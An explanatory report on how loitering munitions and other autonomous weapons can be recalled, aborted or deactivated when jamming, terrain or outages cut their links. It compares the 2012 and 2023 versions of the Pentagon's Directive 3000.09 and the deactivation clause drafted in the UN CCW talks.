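# How autonomous weapons are recalled, aborted or shut down when communications fail

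## What a stop order is and why it may not arrive

A loitering munition, such as Russia's Lancet or the American Switchblade, is an armed drone that waits over an area, then destroys itself by flying into a target. Unlike most missiles, it can stay in the air for some time before a person or software chooses its target. During that time, the reasons for the attack may no longer hold because a truck turns out to be an ambulance, friendly troops move up, or a ceasefire begins.

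A stop order is a message from a person that makes the weapon break off its mission. It works only if it reaches the weapon, often across ground where the enemy is trying to block radio signals. A setting is communications-denied when commanders cannot rely on orders reaching the weapon because of jamming, distance, terrain, water or radio silence. The weapon's behavior in such a setting depends on choices its designers and crew made before launch.

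### One attack, from launch to impact

*Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's interview study for the Australian Army, describes a loitering munition as a drone that flies to a defined area, searches it with or without an operator's direction, cruises overhead and then strikes. Suppose a crew sends one against artillery 50 kilometres away. Before launch, the crew loads a route and a search area, and can cancel without any loss. During transit, and later while the munition circles the search area and sends back video, the operator can redirect it or call it back with minutes to spare.

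Next, the operator selects a target by marking an object in the picture, or software selects one by matching an object to stored target descriptions. The operator can decline to mark anything or, if the design allows it, override the software's choice. The terminal dive may last only seconds. During the dive, the operator can break off the attack until the last abort point, after which the munition is too close and moving too fast for an abort order to prevent impact.

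Operators tend to send the most urgent stop orders over the worst link of the flight, because they run short of time just as the munition drops towards the ground and approaches the enemy's jammers.

### Who selects the target

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies these weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected, though its software may find and rank candidates and steer the weapon on its final approach. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further input from an operator. A specific group means a particular column of tanks, for example, rather than any tank of a given model, so a munition that searches a set area for a type of vehicle is autonomous even though a person chose the area.

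An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can intervene and end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs. People usually use "fully autonomous" to mean the remaining autonomous weapons, which select their own targets with no one able to intervene. The directive has no separate name for these.

The classes describe how a weapon is designed to operate, but a weapon can lose its communications link in use. A supervised weapon behaves like an unsupervised one while it is out of contact. A semi-autonomous munition may fly its final approach without a link and still count as semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target beforehand.

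### The kinds of stop

A stop function is any means designed to make a weapon break off an attack or lose the ability to attack. An abort ends an attack that has already begun, either on an operator's order or through the weapon's own logic. The practical difference among stop functions is whether the weapon has to receive a message.

| Stop | What happens | Must a message arrive? |
|---|---|---|
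| Wave-off | An operator's order breaks off an attack and leaves the weapon in flight and usable | Yes |
| Recall | An order sends the weapon out of the area, to return or land | Yes |
| Stand-down order | An order from command ends the authority to attack, for example at a ceasefire | Yes, to the operator and then to the weapon |
| Abort by onboard logic | Software ends an attack already begun | No |
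| Timeout | A preset time runs out and the weapon stops attacking | No |
| End of the authority period | Too much time has passed since the last valid permission (computer scientists call such a grant a lease) | No; a message has to arrive for the attack to go on |
| Self-destruction | A built-in mechanism destroys the munition | Not necessarily |
| Self-neutralization | A built-in mechanism makes the munition inoperable without destroying it | Not necessarily |
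| Self-deactivation | An essential part, such as a battery, runs out for good | No |

### How a control link works, and how it fails

A control link carries commands up from a ground station to the weapon, and video and status reports back down. A stop order uses the uplink, but the operator relies on the downlink to decide whether to send one. If the downlink fails, the operator may never learn that the weapon needs to be stopped.

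Jamming drowns out the wanted signal. In the Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer compares it to playing a second rapper, at the same speed, over the song someone is trying to follow. A jammer close to the drone has an advantage because, in open space, signal strength falls with the square of distance. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the jammer's signal arrives 400 times as strong. Operators respond by changing frequencies. Molloy reports that the small attack drones of 2023 worked mainly around 868 and 915 megahertz, and that by 2025 they had spread across a range from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, more than jammers along the front could cover. Hopping between frequencies makes a link harder to jam but shortens its control range, as the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov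 notes in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s prominent drone expert “Flash”: Russia’s cheap Molniya drones fly too low*.

An enemy can also imitate the operator and send false commands, which is called spoofing. A weapon that obeyed any stop signal would be easy for an enemy to switch off, so its receiver needs to check who sent the order. A genuine order that arrives garbled may fail this check.

The ground can block a stop order without any enemy interference. The frequencies that carry drone video travel in nearly straight lines, while the Earth's surface curves away beneath them. Over smooth ground, the radio horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With a 10-metre mast and a munition at 300 metres, that gives about 84 kilometres. But if the munition dives on a target 50 kilometres from the mast, it drops below the radio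 horizon at a height of about 80 metres, before impact.

Hills and buildings cut the distance much further. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes flying first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive quadcopters that a pilot steers through video goggles, from up to 10 kilometres away. The link faded as the drones neared the ground, so pilots sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped inertia would carry it there. Crews can fly a second drone to relay the signal, but the enemy can shoot that one down too.

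Stop orders are harder to deliver underwater because seawater absorbs ordinary radio signals within a short distance. To receive one, a submerged weapon has to surface, trail an antenna or cable, or rely on sound, which carries little data and takes about ten seconds to travel 15 kilometres.

Operators sometimes choose not to transmit, because a ground station's signal gives away its position. Molloy's interviewees keep antennas well apart from the crew for the same reason. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes Russian forces systematically locating drone pilots, jammers and command posts, then hitting them with artillery, glide bombs and drones. Such a strike can end the link by killing the operator.

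Satellite navigation often fails along with the link, although it is a separate system. The weapon works out its position from signals sent by satellites some 20,000 kilometres up. These signals are so faint on arrival that a modest jammer can drown them out, and a defender who wants drones to miss has good reason to attack navigation and control together. Jajcay's drones carried no GPS receiver, and he says jamming was so widespread that one would often have been useless. Losing both systems is a problem because several ways of stopping safely depend on position. A munition that cannot determine its position cannot reliably fly home or check that it is still inside its permitted area.

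### How often it happens in Ukraine

The most usable figures come from Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who tracked sorties during six months with one Ukrainian team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of the team's sorties. Friendly jammers that came on without warning accounted for about 3 percent, and interference from other drones for at least 3 percent more.

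The tally comes from one team flying cheap drones with unencrypted analogue radios, so it is weak evidence about loitering munitions, which Jajcay himself rates as more resistant to interference. It also leaves out the missions that the team turned down in advance, some of them because of electronic interference. The 31 percent figure therefore probably underestimates how often the link would have failed for that kind of drone on that stretch of front.

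Other figures are harder to use, and none of them measures how many stop orders failed to arrive. Electronic warfare crews of Ukraine's 413th Regiment reported suppressing 696 Russian drones in 19 days, 646 of them FPVs, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days without firing shot*, but the rate can't be calculated without the number that flew. Two older figures still circulate but are out of date. The figure in Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* covers long-range Shahed-type drones, which at that time mostly followed a preset route by satellite navigation, so it reflects failed navigation more than blocked orders. The estimate of more than 10,000 Ukrainian drones lost a month, which Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine’s drones face an uphill struggle against Russian electronic warfare assets* attributes to the London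 institute RUSI, also lacks a count of flights.

Satellite links such as Starlink are much harder to jam, but they have failed for other reasons. In July 2025 a software fault took Starlink down along the whole front for about two and a half hours, and a drone commander told Reuters that units had postponed several operations, according to Mediafax's *Pana globală Starlink a afectat comunicațiile militare ale Ucrainei*.

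In October 2026 Starshield, the military version of Starlink, stopped working on terminals moving at 100 miles an hour or more. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs it, said he ordered the restriction because Ukraine was breaking the terms of service. A Ukrainian defence ministry insider disputes this in Cybernews' *Here's how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine's defenses*. One Ukrainian commander had dozens of drones on their way to Russian targets when the limit took effect. The video broke up and many of them flew into the ground, and positioning also stopped working properly, according to a second-hand account in Báo Mới's *Máy bay không người lái Ukraine 'rụng như sung'*. The effect on air defence was smaller. Cybernews cites an estimate that Ukraine's interception rate against jet-powered drones fell from 77 to about 74 percent.

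### Two answers to jamming

Makers have responded to jamming with fibre-optic control and onboard guidance, which have opposite effects on a person's ability to stop an attack.

Fibre-optic control replaces the radio link with a glass fibre that unspools behind the drone. Russia first used it at scale in the Kursk region in August 2024, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. Molloy gives typical ranges of 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, with later reports of 40 to 50. Because there is no radio signal to jam, the pilot can steer the drone away until almost the last moment, as long as the fibre doesn't break.

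The fibre can snag, though, and Jajcay notes that a drone trailing one cannot really circle a target or double back without tangling. That rules out most of what a loitering munition does in the air, although some crews land the drone beside a road and wait there for a vehicle. Cost also limits its use. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool rose from around $300 to around $2,500.

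Ukraine relies on drones controlled by fibre-optic cable far less than Russia does. By August 2026 most small Russian FPV drones used fibre, according to *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* (Axe, 2026). The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington relayed a report that, ten months earlier, a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv was still seeing mostly radio-controlled ones.

Onboard terminal guidance lets a drone finish its attack without a radio link. The pilot marks a target in the video, and software tracks it and steers the drone into it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* explains that Ukraine's TFL-1 module keeps guiding the drone to the target if the data link fails. Some of Russia's long-range Geran drones do the same.

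In March 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported an analyst's estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought that year, up from 0.5 percent, and that such drones were three or four times as likely to hit their targets. AI guidance has since spread. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates its large-scale use to 2025 on FPVs and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

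Jajcay's drones fell out of the sky when jammers came on, so jamming acted as a crude and accidental stop function, whether or not the pilot wanted to stop the attack. A drone with terminal guidance flies through the same jamming to its target, while the jamming can still block the pilot's order to turn away.

Suppose a jammer is blocking the link to such a drone a few seconds before the last abort point. The pilot may be content with the attack and send nothing, or may see a family walk into the picture and send a wave-off again and again. The receiver may pick up the same noise in both cases, so the weapon cannot distinguish an order that was blocked from one that was never sent. If a regular "link is up" signal stopped arriving, that would show that contact had been lost, but not what the pilot sent afterwards.

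## What US policy requires

The US rules on stopping an autonomous weapon come mainly from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that classifies weapons by who selects the target. Deputy defense secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version in November 2012, and a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, signed the current one in January 2023. The directive binds the armed services and the rest of the Defense Department, but it is not a law. Human Rights Watch points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

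Neither version of DoD Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to stop when it loses contact with its operator. One sentence in the 2012 version restricted what certain weapons could do in that situation, but the 2023 version dropped it.

| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded or lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not select and attack new targets by itself | No separate rule |
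| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| What testing has to achieve | "Ensure" that weapons meet the requirements | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Minimizing failure | No definition | Reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" |
| Supervised weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending crewed bases and platforms on the spot | Also those defending crewed bases and platforms over a network, or defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
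| Waiver of senior review | Three officials request it; legal review stays compulsory | Any one of four officials may request it; no exception for legal review |
| Mines | Outside the directive | Outside the directive |

### The missing sentence on lost communications

In 2012, the Department of Defense set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons mounted on or built into unmanned platforms. If communications degraded or failed, such a weapon was not to "autonomously select and engage" any target that an authorized operator had not already selected.

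Under the 2012 rule, if an operator marked a fuel truck and jamming then cut the link, the munition could still hit that truck because a person had chosen it. If the truck had driven off, the munition could not search for another. If the link failed before the operator had marked anything, the munition could not attack, but the rule did not specify whether it should fly home, circle or crash.

The 2023 directive leads to nearly the same results in a different way. The munition may still continue to the marked truck. But if its designers intend it to pick a replacement target once the link drops, it has an autonomous mode. The Department of Defense now requires senior review of any weapon with an autonomous mode, apart from some defensive and non-lethal uses. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, gives the Aegis and Patriot air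 defence systems as examples of weapons with several modes.

The 2012 sentence was one of the conditions for skipping senior review, so a service that wanted a drone to choose new targets after losing its link could still ask senior officials for approval. The sentence did not apply to autonomous weapons.

The deletion matters most when a weapon does something its designers never intended. Suppose the marked truck passes behind a building, the tracking software switches to a similar truck, and jamming keeps the operator from correcting it. Testers could check compliance with the 2012 rule by cutting the link and seeing whether the weapon attacked anything new. Under the 2023 directive, such an attack is one of many possible failures that designers have to make acceptably rare.

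The 2023 definition of "failure" lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes, but the 2012 definition did too, so the list does not replace the deleted sentence. In the new part of the definition, minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. It "does not mean" reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

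Scharre takes this to mean that the department does not expect zero failures. Human Rights Watch objects that never engaging may be right for a weapon that targets people or operates without meaningful human control. The passage confirms that designers need not make a weapon abort whenever its link drops. If they had to, an enemy could stop every attack by jamming the link.

The 2023 directive also made the policy stricter by defining "specific target groups." The 2012 version let semi-autonomous weapons attack such groups without defining the term, so a military service could have argued that an operator had selected every tank of one model in an area. The new definition rules out that argument. Scharre considers it the most significant clarification in the 2023 directive.

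It is unclear how the policy applies in some cases. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one, and the brigade cannot send it new instructions because the link is down.

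No official explanation for dropping the lost-link sentence has been found. The department's news article, reprinted as ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), attributes the update to advances in technology and to changes in the department's structure and the security environment, and describes the core of the directive as unchanged. At a briefing for civil society groups five days later, an official explained several other edits. Human Rights Watch's account of the briefing gives reasons for replacing "shall" with "will" and for removing "control" in places, but does not mention lost links. Scharre's line-by-line commentary does not mention the deletion either.

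The drafters may have thought the sentence redundant, because a weapon designed to select new targets after losing its link already counts as autonomous. That is a guess, and it doesn't explain why they dropped such a clear test.

### Stopping at a limit of time or area

The 2023 directive requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. The 2012 version limited only the time. Scharre concludes that under the new wording, the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

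A weapon without a communications link cannot get operator input, so it must end the engagement when it reaches the limit. This is the closest that current US policy comes to requiring an automatic stop. The requirement applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those that do not require senior review.

However, losing contact does not trigger the rule. Suppose a commander approves a 40-minute search of an area five kilometres across. Jamming cuts the link after 10 minutes, and a ceasefire begins after 15. The munition could still attack at 30 minutes and be within every limit the crew loaded before launch.

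The commander wanted that attack at launch but no longer wants it 30 minutes later. The directive doesn't specify which of these intentions the attack must match. Designers can only build to the intentions loaded before launch, because a weapon out of contact can't receive new ones. A commander who sets the time limit is therefore also deciding how long an outdated order may remain in force.

The directive sets no maximum time or area. It also does not specify what a weapon should do if it loses satellite navigation and cannot tell whether it has crossed a boundary. A cautious designer would have the weapon end the engagement once it can no longer confirm that it is inside the permitted area. That would still leave an armed munition in the air, and the directive does not specify what should happen to it.

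The 2023 version also changed the standard of proof. Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons met these requirements. It now has to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do, which Human Rights Watch and Scharre both read as a softer standard. For weapons that need senior review, officials check the time and area limits in the design before development begins. The review before fielding does not repeat this check, but it calls for realistic tests that include enemy action.

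### Switching a weapon off by hand

The directive also requires the operator's controls to give trained operators clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions. The 2023 version adds that the controls should show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. All of this can work at the ground station even while jamming keeps the operator's order from reaching the munition.

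The 2023 version also incorporates the department's AI ethical principles from February 2020. The "governable" principle calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". That would cover a munition that starts chasing the wrong vehicles. It applies poorly to a munition that doesn't receive a ceasefire order, because a munition that attacks its assigned target is doing what its designers intended, even if its commander has changed the order. The principle does not specify whether a person or onboard software must disengage or deactivate the system.

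Pentagon programs follow the department's guidance on responsible AI unevenly. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons. Four said their requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The tenets come from a 2021 memo that does not have the force of a rule, and the division that helps teach them had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. Ten projects are too few to generalize from, and some were at an early stage. Without monitoring, the department could miss a stop function that fails in the field.

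The directive's most demanding requirement for a stop order is in its definition of an operator-supervised weapon, under which operators must be able to intervene in time even when the weapon system has failed. Since the directive counts jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure, a weapon whose only stop function depends on one easily jammed radio link arguably does not qualify. However, the directive does not state this conclusion or require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised. It also does not flatly prohibit autonomous weapons that operators cannot recall after launch.

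Operator-supervised weapons can skip senior review if they serve certain defensive purposes, and the 2023 version of the policy widened this exemption. The 2012 version required the weapon to be located with the people it defended. As Scharre notes, someone there could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand, which requires no radio link. The exemption now also covers networked weapons that defend a base from elsewhere, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. If the network fails, the remote supervisor loses control and there may be nobody nearby to switch the weapon off. The exemption covers only weapons that target equipment rather than people, and it would not cover a loitering munition sent to hunt enemy vehicles.

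### Senior review, waivers and exclusions

An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them are the same both times: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Among other things, they check that the design allows for human judgment, limits the risk to non-targets and guards against tampering.

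A weapon that has already passed review needs a new one if its software, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. A munition approved for use under light jamming might therefore need another review before it is used under much heavier jamming.

The public can't check whether reviewers have ever rejected a weapon because of how it behaved without a communications link. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review. In August 2023 an official said that the review process had started under the updated directive but that the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

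The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 directive listed three officials who could request a waiver, joined by "and". The 2023 directive lists four, joined by "or", so in theory any one of them can ask alone, as Scharre points out. The 2023 waiver clause also drops the 2012 rule that the legal review could not be waived, but this may change little because another part of the directive still requires legal reviews of these weapons.

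The waiver covers only the approval process. The time and area rule, the requirements for operator controls and the duty to test are in other parts of the directive and still apply. But after a waiver, the senior officials no longer have to check that a weapon meets these requirements.

Both versions of the directive exclude mines, so the time and area rule does not apply to them, even though a mine can kill someone long after the fighting ends. The directive does not define a mine, which leaves some doubt about whether a drone that lands beside a road and waits for a vehicle to pass counts as one. The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, including wire-guided ones. This exclusion probably covers a fibre-optic drone that a pilot steers all the way to impact.

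### The overdue 2026 revision

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the defense secretary, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The deadline was September 3, but no revision had appeared publicly by early December.

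The 2023 version therefore remains the latest public text. The department may have finished a revision without releasing it, and the public does not know how a new version would treat lost communications links.

The memorandum requires military AI to be both controllable and robust. Controllability means people can monitor and correct a system, which requires some form of contact with it. Robustness means a system keeps performing in varied conditions, including ones outside its intended use. A munition that continues its mission despite jamming is more robust but harder to control. The memorandum does not specify which quality takes priority when the link fails.

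The memo also orders agencies to make sure no company or adversary can disable an AI system that US forces depend on. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former AI chief at the National Security Agency, reads this as a ban on "kill switches" controlled by vendors. The military can still have its own stop functions.

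Outside experts have suggested other changes. Just Security has called for a clearer definition of "specific target group." CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that selects targets and decides when to strike. Under that definition, a stop order might have to reach the software as well as the munitions already in flight.

The US military changed its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for choosing what to fire at, in April 2026. Bloomberg reviewed the new version, which the Pentagon did not publish. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine's chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that US forces may need completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded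 that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

The doctrine does not replace the directive, but it describes a shift from people starting each attack to people only monitoring, which would make the communications link more important. A person who only monitors can no longer prevent an attack by doing nothing and has to get a stop order through.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, to build and supply autonomous systems across the military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is still a plan. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* gives a target date of October 1, 2027, and says the Senate would have to confirm its commander. Support in Congress looks uncertain, according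 to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The office preparing the command is already at work, and its tasks include designing a purchasing process that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding.

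## What states have proposed in the UN weapons talks

Directive 3000.09 applies only to the US military. The closest thing to a worldwide discussion of stop functions takes place in Geneva, under the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has separate protocols for particular weapons, including mines and incendiaries. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a text. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they agreed in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts on these weapons, which began discussions in 2017.

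In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" but did not decide whether it would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, gathered states' proposals into successive drafts known as the rolling text. One clause in it deals with switching weapons off.

### Two earlier approaches

In working papers of 2018 and 2022, China defined the weapons that concerned it by five characteristics. One was "impossibility for termination", meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started. The others were lethality, the absence of human control throughout a task, indiscriminate effects, and an ability to learn beyond what people expect. The 2022 paper calls weapons with these characteristics unacceptable. It says that acceptable weapons remain under human control and that a person can suspend them at any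 time.

On the usual reading, a weapon counts as unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. A working abort button would therefore be enough to exclude it. Few armed forces would want a weapon that nobody could ever stop, so the category covers almost nothing that anyone is likely to build.

China's standard for acceptable weapons is much stricter. If a person has to be able to suspend a munition at any time, a stop order must always be able to reach it, and jamming makes that impossible for a radio-controlled munition. A munition with an abort function therefore fits neither category while its link is jammed, because it has that function but nobody can use it.

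In draft articles submitted in 2023, the United States and several allies treated self-destruct, self-deactivation and self-neutralization mechanisms as precautions that states could build into weapons, along with limits on targets, time and area. These mechanisms can work without receiving a signal, so jamming may not stop them, but one that runs on a timer cannot respond if the operator changes their mind.

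### The clause of December 2025

The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) combines the two approaches. Under one clause, states should ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" contain mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization.

The clause belongs to a list of measures through which "States should ensure such context-appropriate human judgement and control". The word "should" makes these measures recommendations. The list is introduced by "inter alia" ("among other things"), so states may use measures that are not on it. The text was also provisional, because the group worked on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed.

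Other parts of the draft are firmer and prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. Using a munition that could search for targets for days, with no way to abort and no time limit, might violate that prohibition regardless of what the deactivation clause recommends.

The clause covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. It therefore probably excludes a drone that can only finish an attack on a target its pilot has marked, even though jamming can keep the pilot from calling the drone back.

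### What "and/or" allows

A designer can satisfy the clause with a way to deactivate the weapon, a built-in mechanism, or both. The table shows what each choice would mean for a munition that is already searching for targets when a ceasefire begins and jamming blocks the order to stop.

| Design | Consistent with the clause? | What the munition does after the blocked order |
|---|---|---|
| Radio abort, no built-in mechanism | Yes, if "timely" describes the design rather than the conditions of use | Goes on searching and may attack |
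| Self-destruct timer, no abort | Yes | Goes on searching until the timer runs out |
| Radio abort and self-destruct timer | Yes | Goes on searching until the timer runs out |
| Software timeout that only ends the search, no abort | Doubtful, because a timeout is not one of the three listed mechanisms | Stops attacking at the timeout but may stay armed |
| No abort and no built-in mechanism | No | Goes on searching until it attacks or runs out of power |

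A timer satisfies the clause only if it triggers one of the listed mechanisms. A timeout that makes the munition stop attacking and fly home is not on the list, although it would protect civilians better than a mechanism that blows the munition up an hour later. It fits better under a separate measure in the same draft, which recommends limits on a weapon's targets, duration, area and number of engagements.

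Self-deactivation can be as simple as a battery running out for good, which eventually happens to every battery-powered loitering munition. A manufacturer could therefore argue that an ordinary flight battery meets the clause, although nobody chose it as a safeguard and the warhead may still be live on the ground. The word "mechanisms" suggests features that designers add on purpose, but the draft contains no definition.

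"Deactivated" is also undefined. A wave-off leaves the munition usable, so it does not deactivate the weapon in the ordinary sense. Operators may still prefer a wave-off, because switching off a munition in the air makes it fall on whatever is below.

There are sound practical reasons not to require both kinds of stop in every weapon. A submerged weapon may be unable to receive an order in time, and an enemy could imitate the stop orders that any receiver accepts. A self-destruct charge adds a hazard for the crew that stores and launches the munition, and it is unsuitable for a drone that is meant to return. These reasons justify letting the choice depend on where the weapon will operate, but the clause also permits relying on a radio abort alone where everyone expects jamming, which they do not justify.

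### What "timely" means without a link

The draft does not say what the time is measured against. A switch-off that takes one minute is timely if the munition is still 20 minutes from its search area, but too slow if it has begun a dive that lasts a few seconds. The Pentagon's definition of an operator-supervised weapon is clearer because it requires that operators be able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs.

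When the link is down, an operator cannot deactivate the weapon remotely. Whether the weapon still meets the clause depends on the meaning of "can be deactivated". If the phrase describes the design, a radio abort that works on the test range is enough, even if jamming blocks it in use. If it describes the weapon in the conditions where it is used, a state that expects jamming cannot rely on a radio abort and has to build in a mechanism that works without a message from the operator.

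The second reading makes better sense of the clause. The clause appears in a list of ways to ensure human control that is appropriate to the context, and heavy jamming is part of the context. The second reading would also make "and/or" a real choice between an abort where orders will get through and a built-in mechanism where they may not. But a government that preferred the cheaper design could defend the first reading from the same words.

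The second reading also has a gap. It would allow a munition with a six-hour self-destruct timer and no way to abort, because "timely" applies only to deactivation and not to the mechanisms. The recommended limit on duration might prevent this, but the draft, like the US directive, sets no maximum.

### From the June draft to the final week

The chair circulated a new version of the rolling text on 5 June 2026 and placed it in the group's draft final report on 7 July, according to his remarks in the United Nations' meeting transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The UN produces these transcripts by speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, so their wording may not be exact. The measures on human control were now in paragraph 36.

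The deactivation clause was still in the text when the group's last session began. In a statement published by Human Rights Watch as *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty told delegates on 1 September that the paragraph included the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" a weapon, and urged them to keep it. Her summary is too brief to show whether the clause still contained the words "timely" and "and/or".

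Docherty also wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". The United Kingdom preferred "control and human judgment", arguing that people exercise judgment while states put measures of control over their systems. The word order matters for stop functions because a self-destruct timer is plainly a measure of control over a system, but it is harder to call it human control when it goes off, since no person may know where the munition is at that moment.

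The 2021 position on autonomous weapons of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war, goes further than the rolling text. The ICRC recommended rules that ensure effective human supervision and timely intervention and deactivation. It did not offer a built-in mechanism as an alternative to supervision, so a munition with a timer but no abort would not meet its recommendation.

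By August 2026 the ICRC was mainly defending the draft. It wrote in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the level of detail in paragraph 36(a) to (d) "must not be lost". It did not ask for a stronger deactivation clause. It proposed two additions, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule that the rest may target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC noted that the December text had contained the second restriction but the new draft had dropped it.

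That deletion affects how often someone will need to stop a weapon. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. If a munition has already been sent to attack that bus, someone has to get a stop order through to it. A tank very rarely becomes a civilian object, although its crew may surrender. Restricting a weapon to targets like tanks therefore removes some of the situations in which a blocked order would kill civilians.

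### Who wanted a weaker or stronger text

The chair moved negotiations over paragraph 36 into informal evening sessions on 2 and 3 September and limited the first to parties to the convention. The public transcripts reveal more about the paragraphs around the deactivation clause, which affect how strong the clause is.

The United States objected to the idea behind the clause. At the group's March session, it rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella 2026, *CCW Report*, Vol. 14, No. 2). Many delegations considered this too weak to protect civilians. A commander can exercise judgement and care before launch by choosing the area, targets and time limit, whereas control suggests that someone can still affect the weapon afterwards. The American wording would make it easier to justify a munition that nobody can recall.

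In September the US delegation also opposed the prohibition on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited. It called the paragraph unclear and said that existing prohibitions covered the matter, according to the United Nations transcript of 2 September. It was willing to work with the concepts of anticipating and limiting effects, but not to base a new prohibition on them.

Russia tried to remove a paragraph under which states would take the agreed measures into account in design, development and use, arguing that another paragraph already dealt with the stages of development. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, wanted the paragraph to apply to the whole text. The wording matters more here than in most weapons rules because a crew cannot add an abort receiver or a self-destruct mechanism to a munition in flight.

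Russia's broader position leaves even less room for a common standard. At a preparatory meeting later in September, its delegate said human control was important but states should choose its "specific forms and methods" themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Under this approach, one country could rely on a radio abort and another on a battery running down, and neither would have to show that its method worked under jamming.

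Pakistan made the most developed argument on the other side. Its delegate said that people can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if its behavior is predictable, and that this judgment means little unless the weapon is also reliable. He added that nobody can investigate an attack afterwards if the system's actions cannot be traced and explained. Russia had said earlier that it still did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them.

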